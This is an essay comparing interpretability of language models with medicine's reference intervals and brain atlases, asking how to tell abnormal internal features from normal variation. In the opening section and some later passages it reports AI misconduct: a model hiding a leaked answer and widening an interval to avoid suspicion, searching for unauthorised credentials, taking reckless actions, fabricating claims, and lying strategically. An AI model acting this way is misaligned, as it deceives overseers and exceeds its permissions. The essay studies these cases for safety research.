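# Lack of a normal-anatomy baseline when interpreting neural networks

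## What do researchers see inside a neural network, and why ask what is normal?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as reverse engineering a network's computation to give a complete account of it, ideally one as explicit as a computer program. Researchers can now find patterns of numbers inside large language models that track recognisable things, such as a bridge, a programming error or a lie. But they have no agreed description of a normal model to compare these patterns with. Medicine has such a description of the body in its anatomical atlases and reference intervals (ranges of values measured in healthy people), and radiologists rely on that knowledge to call a scan abnormal.

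The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on testing the model, gives an example of this gap. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they held the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search query, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without mentioning the leak, and it widened the confidence interval so that the result would look, in the words of its written reasoning, "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals at each step. They found nothing concerning active during the search query, which suggests that the leak was an accident. But as the model chose its interval, patterns labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" became active. Anthropic has not seen this kind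 of cover-up in the final version.

Suppose an outside examiner knew only that a new model contains a pattern that responds to deception, and that the pattern has just responded. The examiner could not tell whether other models contain the same pattern, though every model trained on novels and court reports may well have it. Nor could the examiner tell whether the response was strong or just the brief, weak response that any model produces in a difficult situation. It would also be unclear whether the pattern is harmful, since it might cause the concealment, merely accompany it, or be part of the mechanism that usually prevents it.

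### From weights to features

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the old one. The model uses the last list to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The multipliers in this arithmetic are the network's weights. A large model has many billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use it. The list that a layer computes is called an activation, and it changes with every input.

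A training run starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and an algorithm then adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Two runs that differ only in their seed finish with different weights. The long first stage, pretraining, uses general text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains that model further to change its behaviour, for instance to make it a helpful assistant. Nobody writes the weights by hand or works from a blueprint at any stage, so researchers have to learn what belongs inside a language model by examining language models.

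The natural place to start is a single neuron, one position in the list of numbers. Many neurons are hard to interpret. Bereska and Gavves give the example of one that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own mixture of neurons. This is possible because a space with very many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and the slight overlap between them causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. On this view, the unit worth studying is a feature, a direction in the network's activations that appears to stand for one recognisable thing.

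To find features, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, its dictionary. An invented example shows the idea. Take an activation of only four numbers, (2.46, 1.2, 1.72, 1.6), where a real one has thousands, and a dictionary of six features. One of them, "secrecy", is the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). Another, "statistics", is (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8). Then

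3 × (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) = (2.4, 1.2, 1.8, 1.6),

which is very nearly the activation. The sparse autoencoder therefore gives secrecy a strength of 3, statistics a strength of 2, and the other four features zero. Now suppose one of those four is "cats", with the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0). Someone who watched only the first neuron could not tell secrecy at strength 3 from cats at strength 4, since both put 2.4 in that position. The full list separates them. What the reconstruction leaves out is (0.06, 0, −0.08, 0), exactly a tenth of the cats direction. That could be a faint trace of cats or it could be noise, and the tool discards it either way.

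Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the general version for a dictionary of F features as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here x is the activation, x̂ the rebuilt version, dᵢ the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) its strength, and b a constant offset (zero in the example above). The autoencoder's first layer computes the strengths. For each feature it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a learned constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. If the weights for cats are the same as its direction, the sum comes to 0.1, and a learned constant of −0.2 is enough to switch the feature off. The second layer adds up the directions. Training adjusts both layers so as to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

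$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse, and the second grows as the description uses more features or stronger ones. Researchers choose λ to balance the accuracy of the description against its length.

Templeton and colleagues applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may be left unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

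These features start out unlabelled, so a person or another AI model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. Some labels fit well. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the strongest responses of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all to references to the bridge, though weaker responses extended to other San Francisco landmarks. Researchers can also artificially raise or lower a feature's strength and watch how the model's behaviour changes, a technique called steering. When Templeton and colleagues held a "secrecy" feature at five times its observed maximum, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

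A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out one computation. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei gives the example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then triggers "Austin".

Not everyone accepts that features of this kind are the right parts to catalogue. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that ordinary neurons are mostly legible. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative ends, counted separately) have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started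 at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, in an older model and with weaker tools. Cammarata calls the new account a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as "one job". If it is right, researchers could stop using sparse autoencoders, which would remove one source of doubt about what they see, but they would still need to know which neurons an ordinary model has.

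### The brain scan

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the 2025 essay to argue that interpretability needed to speed up, because AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to look inside it. In the long run, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" for AI models with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and flaws that jailbreaks use to get past a model's safeguards. The scan would also identify the cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Amodei warns that training a model directly on what interpretability tools report would destroy the scan's value as an independent check.

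The essay's comparison with magnetic resonance imaging is a good one, but it leaves out that diagnosing a patient from a scan requires knowing what scans of healthy people look like and how much they vary, since healthy people differ a good deal. Several items on Amodei's list need a similar baseline. A weakness is relative to some expected level of performance, and a "tendency" to deceive is a rate, which has to be compared with an expected rate. Amodei does imagine a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to follow the treatment, using the earlier image as the standard. That comparison can show whether the patient has changed, but not whether the patient was well to begin with. Interpretability tools that compare a model with its earlier self have the same limit, including the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once.

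### Real, unusual, bad

Discussions of alarming features tend to conflate whether something is really there, whether it is unusual, and whether it is bad. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

Whether researchers find a feature for a concept depends partly on how the features are labeled. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a game that rewards lying and got strategic lies from every family of models they tried, 38 models in all. In the models they could examine with sparse autoencoders, features automatically labeled as related to "deception" rarely fired during the lies, and steering more than 100 deception-related features failed to prevent lying. In the Mythos Preview episode, by contrast, the expected features did fire. The two teams studied different models with different dictionaries. DeLeeuw and colleagues,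 who call their results preliminary, relied on automatic labels to choose features, while Anthropic's monitoring of training looked mainly for features that separated matched pairs of texts with and without the concept. Anthropic's monitoring also selected transcripts because a feature had fired strongly in them, so it could not count deceptions during which no feature did.

The lack of a particular feature also doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares detecting deception in Google's Gemma-2-27B from raw activations with detecting it from sparse autoencoder features at one layer. The features brought no clear improvement, and on most datasets they scored the same or slightly lower. So information about deception is present in that model too. This doesn't show that Gemma contains the feature Anthropic found in Claude, since two models can carry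 the same information but arrange it quite differently.

A control helps with this first kind of doubt. Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions related to the model's awareness of being tested. For comparison, they also steered with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between sentences about a train arriving and a train leaving. If these control directions had changed behaviour as much, the effect would have come from steering itself. Their effects were smaller or not statistically significant.

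To find unusual transcripts during training, Anthropic measured the peak strength of each chosen feature in each transcript and flagged the transcript if that peak fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. This cutoff resembles a reference interval and helps researchers decide what to read first. But it will flag about one in a hundred transcripts of the calibration kind even if all of them are harmless, and a fault that is common in the calibration set becomes harder to detect. It also compares transcripts within a single model, so it can't show whether the model itself is unusual. Comparing settings is more informative. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, and hidden signs of it in only about 0.3% of some 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions. The coding sessions provide a point of comparison for the audits, though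 only for one model, and Anthropic cautions that ordinary use with higher stakes might produce more false signs.

Developers also compare models informally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a search through internal activations with a tool that turns them into plain-language explanations. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. In some cases, the model made something up while its internals represented the claim as fabricated. The company judged the set "consistent with what has been observed in prior models" and saw no sign of significant misalignment. Its earlier models serve as a rough baseline here, but the judgement doesn't include a measured range that an outsider could check.

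A feature's label can also badly mislead researchers about harm. Templeton and colleagues warned in 2024 that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things. Anthropic had to discard groups of Mythos Preview transcripts because the model was only reading about the flagged concept or writing fiction about it. In one steering experiment, the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Turning the feature down reduced the searching, and the model went about the task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic attributes this to the feature encoding both the forbidden act and its badness. At low strength it can make the act more likely, and at high strength it sets off a refusal.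 An examiner who found this feature unusually strong in a new model could not tell from that alone whether to worry, and a model without it might be more dangerous.

A sign can be common in AI models and still point to something harmful. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, an intermediate model, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. By September such signs were familiar. If every model in a family shares a fault, it will look normal when the newest model is compared with its predecessors.

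## How does medicine tell disease from normal variation?

Doctors judge a finding by how often it occurs in healthy people who otherwise resemble the patient. For example, wear in the discs between vertebrae, called disc degeneration, is common even in people without back pain. Researchers pooled 33 studies of 3,110 such people and estimated that 37% of 20-year-olds and 96% of 80-year-olds had disc degeneration. The estimates for bulging discs were 30% and 84%. Doctors have often treated a worn disc as the cause of a patient's back pain, sometimes with surgery that did not help. A radiologist who had only scanned people in pain would have seen degeneration in nearly all the older ones and could easily have taken it for the cause.

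A common finding can still be informative. In *MRI Findings of Disc Degeneration*, Brinjikji, Diehn and colleagues (2015) compared adults aged 50 or younger with and without back pain. The odds of disc degeneration were 2.24 times as high in the group with pain (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 4.15). If half of pain-free people had a degenerated disc, that ratio would imply about 69% among people in pain. Seeing degeneration on a scan therefore raises the probability that a person has back pain, but it doesn't establish the cause of a particular patient's pain.

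These percentages also depend on what the radiologist counts as a finding. Findings unrelated to the reason for a scan are called incidental. *Magnetic resonance imaging of the spine in a pediatric population*, a Brazilian study, reports a prevalence of 21% in children's necks, compared with 4.7% in an earlier study. The Brazilian researchers attribute the higher figure to an inverted neck curve, which they counted as a finding and saw in most of the examinations. Counts of "deception" features in neural networks would also depend on how researchers label the features.

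### Shared coordinates

To compare two brains, researchers have to know that they are looking at the same place in both. An atlas solves this by giving every location three coordinates. The most influential one, by Talairach and Tournoux, grew out of a coordinate system for guiding deep brain surgery. It was based on the preserved brain of one 60-year-old woman, and little is recorded about her health. Dickie, Shenkin and colleagues (2017), in *Whole Brain Magnetic Resonance Image Atlases*, point out that the atlas makers warned in their foreword that the method was "valid with precision only for the brain under consideration". The labels were also less precise than they looked. According to *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, they covered only one hemisphere, and the makers assigned regions that anatomists define by cell structure without examining any tissue under a microscope. They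 compared the brain by eye with older drawings instead.

In the early 1990s, researchers replaced the single brain with an average. The Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) describes how they built the template, MNI305, from scans of 305 healthy young people. They marked anatomical landmarks by hand on 250 of the scans, matched them to the same landmarks in the Talairach atlas, and averaged the results into a first, blurry template. Software then aligned the original scans to that template, which reduced the errors of hand marking and gave a sharper average. The other 55 scans were aligned only by software, according to *Perspectives on Optimized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Based on Spatial Electric Field Modeling*.

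The automatic step uses a simple formula. A point x in the scan moves to a new position

$$x' = R\,S\,x + t$$

where S stretches or shrinks the brain along three axes, R rotates it about three axes, and t shifts it in three directions. That makes nine numbers for the whole brain. The software adjusts them until the moved scan resembles the template as closely as possible. Nine numbers can correct for the size and tilt of a head, but they can't line up individual folds. Non-linear methods therefore add a warp field, which gives each location its own displacement, and then recalculate the image on the template's grid.

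The usual template today, MNI152, averages 152 scans that researchers aligned to MNI305 with a nine-parameter linear alignment. *CerebrA, registration and manual label correction of Mindboggle-101 atlas for MNI-ICBM152 template* explains that a 2009 edition uses non-linear alignment. Today's coordinates therefore still derive, through two averages, from one woman's brain. This does little harm as long as researchers treat the coordinates as a convention, like the choice of Greenwich for zero longitude. Treating the template as a picture of a normal brain is riskier, because an average brain can itself be a little unusual. MNI notes that MNI305 is somewhat larger than most individual brains because of the differences left over after linear alignment.

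The template also reflects the people in it. MNI's *Linear ICBM Average Brain (ICBM152) Stereotaxic Registration Model* gives their ages as 18 to 44, with a mean of 25, and lists 129 of the 152 as Caucasian. Dickie and colleagues reviewed 66 brain atlases and found that they included few subjects aged 5 to 18 or over 60. Old brains have larger fluid-filled spaces, and aligning them to a young template can stretch or distort them. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* warns that different software packages can put the same structure in significantly different places, even with the same template.

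### Ranges from healthy people

An atlas shows where a structure is, but not how large it may be before a doctor should worry. Laboratory medicine has dealt with that kind of question the longest. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, recounts that before the 1960s each laboratory worked out its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of people. In 1969, Gräsbeck and Saris introduced the reference interval as a replacement, which covers the middle 95% of results from a properly defined healthy population. The new name avoided the word "normal", which can mean healthy, common, desirable or distributed along a bell curve. Philosophers still dispute how the first two meanings are related.

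Choosing the healthy population is the difficult part. *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods* says that reference individuals should ideally resemble the patients in everything except the disease. Timbrell notes that Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than other groups, but laboratories based their ranges mainly on white people, and so probably missed cases of deficiency among Black patients. Researchers also have to decide which conditions disqualify a volunteer. For example, troponin, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack, also rises with sepsis, a clot in the lung, or extreme exertion.

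The standard laboratory guideline asks for at least 120 people. If researchers sort their results from lowest to highest, 3 fall below the interval, 3 fall above it and 114 lie inside. The figure of 120 follows from a further requirement, that laboratories should know how uncertain each limit is and give it a 90% confidence interval. This allows a 5% risk of error on either side. Take the lower limit, the value that 2.5% of healthy people fall below. If researchers assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, the confidence interval can reach down only as far as the lowest result in the sample. That result fails to reach below the true limit only if every person sampled happens to be above it, and with n people the probability of this is

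$$0.975^{\,n}$$

For 100 people it is 8%, which is too high. For 120 it is 4.8%, just inside the allowance.

The minimum of 120 people applies to each subgroup that needs its own range. *Starting Age for Screening Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatotic Liver Disease in Children* covered six school grades, so it needed at least 720 children. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* recommends that the uncertainty in each limit of a range be less than a fifth of the range's width. As few as 55 people may be enough for this if the results follow a bell curve, but a very lopsided distribution can require far more than 120.

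The reference interval is defined to include 95% of healthy people, so the 5% who fall outside it do not reflect a rate of disease. Timbrell notes that no theory singles out 95% as the best choice. The choice rests on the idea that two standard deviations is suitably far from the mean.

### Ranges that depend on age and sex

A single normal range is of little use for a quantity that changes with age. Paediatricians therefore use growth charts, which compare a child's height with that of other children of the same age and sex. A normative model does the same for any measurement. *Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022) combined 123,984 MRI scans from more than 100 studies, covering 101,457 people aged from 115 days after conception to 100 years. It used the scans of healthy controls to draw curves of the volume of grey matter, white matter and other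 tissues by age.

Their model treats a healthy person's volume as a draw from a probability distribution whose centre, spread and skew it estimates from the data. For the centre, μ, it has roughly the form

$$\log \mu = a + a_{\text{sex}} + a_{\text{software}} + g(\text{age}) + \gamma_{\text{study}}$$

Here a is a constant, the next two terms adjust for sex and for the version of the image-processing software, g is a smooth curve over age, and γ is an offset for the study that supplied the scan. A similar equation lets the spread change with age. A person's centile is the percentage of the distribution for their age and sex that lies below their value.

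Suppose, as an invented example, that grey matter volume in healthy 30-year-old women follows a bell curve with a median of 700 ml and a standard deviation of 50 ml. A 30-year-old woman with 640 ml is 1.2 standard deviations below the median, at about the 12th centile. If the median for 80-year-old women is 600 ml with the same spread, an 80-year-old woman with 640 ml is at about the 79th centile. The study offset also affects the result. If the scanner reads 20 ml too high, the younger woman's true volume is 620 ml, which puts her near the 5th centile.

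This offset is the main practical obstacle to using the charts. Bethlehem and colleagues needed more than 100 scans from a new study to estimate it reliably. They do not offer the charts for diagnosing individual patients, and they acknowledge that their data over-represent Europeans and North Americans. More data can also shift the baseline. Grey matter volume peaked at 5.9 years in their curves, two to three years later than in earlier reports that used smaller samples with narrower age ranges.

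Even a good chart only partly separates sick people from healthy ones, because a serious disease can shift a whole group's measurements and still leave most of its members within the normal range. The largest difference that Bethlehem and colleagues report was in the grey matter volume of women with Alzheimer's disease, whose median was at the 14th centile. At least half of these women were therefore at or above the 14th centile, and a 95% interval flags low values only below the 2.5th.

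Recent work scores deviation region by region. Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri (2026), in *BrainNorm*, trained a neural network on about 38,000 scans of people without recorded neurological disorders. It turns each of 218 brain regions into a list of numbers, much like an activation in a language model, and learns a healthy template for every region at every age from 10 to 100 in steps of a tenth of a year. A region's deviation is one minus its similarity to the template for the person's age, and the score for the whole brain averages the K regions that deviate most:

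$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top }K}(1 - s_p)$$

In people with Alzheimer's disease, the regions with the largest deviations included the hippocampus, and in people with frontotemporal dementia they were in the frontal and temporal lobes. Both results agree with what neurologists already knew.

Like the older tools, BrainNorm needs every scan in MNI152 coordinates and does less well on unfamiliar scanners. On new scans from the collection used for training, it named the right region at the first attempt 97% of the time. That fell to 78% on healthy people from ADNI, a long-running Alzheimer's study, and rose to 90% after further training on healthy people from the new studies. The score D is meaningful only when compared with the scores of healthy people, because every brain, however healthy, has K regions that deviate most.

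### Many tests at once

A 95% range copes reasonably well with one measurement, but false alarms build up as measurements multiply. If a healthy person takes n independent tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside its reference interval is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

The chance of at least one abnormal result is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20. Timbrell cautions that the formula assumes the tests are independent, which real tests often aren't. When results rise and fall together, the abnormal ones cluster in fewer people, so the chance of having at least one is lower.

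Suppose researchers had a 95% reference interval for each feature in a dictionary of 65,536, perhaps for how often it is active on a standard set of texts. A normal model would have, on average, 0.05 × 65,536, or about 3,277, features outside their intervals. If the features were independent, about 95% of normal models would have between 3,170 and 3,390 such features. Correlation between features would not change the average, but it could make this range much wider. Among some three thousand abnormal readings, an examiner would very likely find a few for features with alarming labels.

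Stricter limits produce fewer false flags, and neuroscientists routinely correct for the number of tests because without a correction a dead salmon can appear to show brain activity. Timbrell reports a proposal by Jørgensen and colleagues to use the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th, which would cut the chance of a false result in 10 tests from 40% to 1%. Applied to the dictionary, an interval holding the central 99.9% would leave about 66 false flags. But stricter limits miss more real faults, and finding them takes more healthy subjects. By the same reasoning that gives 120 people for a 95% interval, a 99.9% interval needs about 6,000. To bring the chance of even one false flag among 65,536 features down to about 5%, researchers would need nearly 8 million reference models. Assuming a bell curve would greatly reduce these numbers, but researchers would have to trust the curve far out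 in its tails, where there are almost no data to check it.

Doctors can also simply repeat the test. When an extreme result is partly due to chance, the next one tends to be closer to the average. Researchers could likewise measure a flagged feature again on new text, and many flags would probably disappear. Those that remained would be stable peculiarities of the model, which might or might not be harmful.

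### What the baselines rest on

All of this depends on human bodies sharing a plan. Researchers built MNI305 by marking the same landmarks in 250 brains, which was possible because every brain had them. Two networks trained from different seeds may not share the same features, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether a feature in one has a counterpart in the other. Medicine also has a practically unlimited supply of subjects, yet the brain charts took more than 100 studies to draw and still have little data for fetuses, newborns and people in their thirties.

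Most importantly, doctors can check the label "healthy" against something other than the measurement itself. Pathologists examine tissue after death, and earlier post-mortem reports agree with the charts of Bethlehem and colleagues on the ages at which white matter and the deeper grey matter reach their greatest volume. Doctors can also follow people over time. The same team had repeated scans for 9,306 people, whose centiles mostly stayed very stable. Centiles varied slightly but significantly more in people who went from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease.

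Sometimes such a check shows that the baseline is wrong. Doctors use the enzyme alanine aminotransferase as a sign of liver damage, and for years the upper limits were 40 units per litre for men and 30 for women. The supposedly healthy group used to set those limits had included people with undiagnosed liver conditions such as fatty liver disease. In 2002, researchers applied stricter criteria for who counted as healthy, and the limits fell to 30 and 19. The new limits increased sensitivity by 21.3%, catching more liver disease, but reduced specificity by 8.9%, causing more false alarms. Enzyme values alone could not have revealed the mistake, because the normal range was partly based on people with fatty livers.

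## Which internal parts of language models have been mapped?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of a language model's internals. It covers a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model completes rhymes, adds numbers, suggests diagnoses and refuses dangerous requests, among other things. They compare their work to biology after the invention of the microscope, and training to evolution.

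### How researchers trace a circuit

Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each contains several attention heads, which separately select the earlier tokens to read from. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) use neurons to process the information at each token. The researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has a dictionary of features like a sparse autoencoder's, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and all later ones.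 The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The substitute for a small 18-layer test model produced the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder missed, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This doesn't prove that it computes that output in the same way, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

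With attention held fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product,

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the source's strength and w is the weight of the link between them. Adding up all the effects that arrive at a feature gives its total input. Suppose, as an invented example, that a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and a link of weight 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 2. If an error node contributes another 0.5, Dallas accounts for 80% of the input to Texas.

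Even a short prompt can have millions of links, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the links and convert those arriving at each node into shares that add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along routes of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Here I is the identity matrix, A covers direct links, A² covers routes with two links, and so on. In the example, suppose that a "say Austin" feature gets 60% of its input from Texas, 30% from "say a capital" and 10% directly from Dallas. If Dallas's only other route to the feature is through Texas, its total influence is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.58. This is nearly as much as Texas's 0.60, although Dallas has the weakest direct link of the three. Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically makes the graph ten times smaller and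 loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. A person then reads the remaining graph, labels the features and groups similar ones.

The result describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers steer groups of features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. But the substitute's predictions got worse with every layer after the intervention, so long chains of steps need more checking than short ones.

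### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows Haiku following the chain from Amodei's example, from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The "capital" features contribute through a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital. The graph also shows a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks like a memorised association, so the model appears to use both routes at the same time.

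When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they took the "California" features from a second prompt, which had Oakland in place of Dallas, and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas". Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap would have made no difference if Haiku had relied on the shortcut alone.

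### The "can't answer" circuit

Haiku has no information about anyone called Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it cannot find a record. A group of "can't answer" features drives this reply. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the group, so the model declines by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen this default, and they too seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the default, and the model answers "basketball". Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

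The same circuit helps to explain an error that Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper by other people. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although Haiku lacked the fact it needed. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

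The fault in the Karpathy case is that the "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active. Attribution graphs show only active features, and tens of millions of others are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report that the team identified the relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. This comparison gave the team a small baseline within one model, and without it they would have had little reason to look for the missing activity.

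### A description of one specimen

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call the sample biased. Even these examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

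The method gives no clear result for three quarters of prompts. If a circuit known from Haiku doesn't appear in a new model's graph, an examiner therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the circuit or the method failed. Lindsey and colleagues say that a search that found no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Even within Haiku, the features found vary between prompts. When Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active in all of them, so a person had to decide to treat several narrower features as one part.

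A biologist might compare this work to a type specimen, the individual on which a taxonomist bases the description of a species. A type specimen settles what a name refers to, but it doesn't have to be typical. Similarly, the Haiku study established what a "can't answer" circuit is, but not how strong one usually is or how many models have one. It also describes particular events. In a later joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations call attribution graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

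### The same circuits in other models

The route from Dallas to Austin has held up best. The joint review reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, also activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, again alongside shortcuts. In a similar intervention shown on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make attribution graphs, suppressing the "capital" step changes the answer from Austin to Texas. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that Gemma's circuits for this kind of reasoning "look similar" to Claude's, but they judged this by eye and did not score the similarity.

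Other groups have reproduced the method more than the specific circuits. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied it to how GPT-2 chooses a number greater than a given one, using a transcoder that matched 59% of tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also accepts images, and again relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

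The evidence for the "can't answer" circuit in other models is more mixed. Before the Haiku study, Ferrando and colleagues had found features for known people and things in Gemma 2 that suppress refusals, so that part of the mechanism exists in at least two model families. But in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, and it refused only 147, all about events after its training data ended. It never refused obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up, which looked more like an ordinary attempt to answer with a fact missing. These results suggest that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default where Haiku declines. If so, an inactive "can't answer" feature could be a warning sign in Haiku but normal in Qwen3-1.7B.

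Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, come closest to measuring a range. They studied ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question x, they took the highest score that the model gave to any token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score for any token that begins an admission of ignorance:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

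A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. They then attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In separate runs, they also pushed all the gates to open or to close. The circuit consists of the attention heads and MLPs whose gates resisted this pressure.

Every model had such a circuit, containing between 2.0% and 11.8% of its heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. Both extremes were Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion and the 4-billion version, so a model's family is a poor guide to what is normal for it. Parts that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than parts that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to change the result. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%. This order, with answering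 first, seems to differ from Haiku's, where the default is to decline and recognition suppresses that default. But whole heads and MLPs are much coarser units than transcoder features, so the two accounts may describe different levels of the same process.

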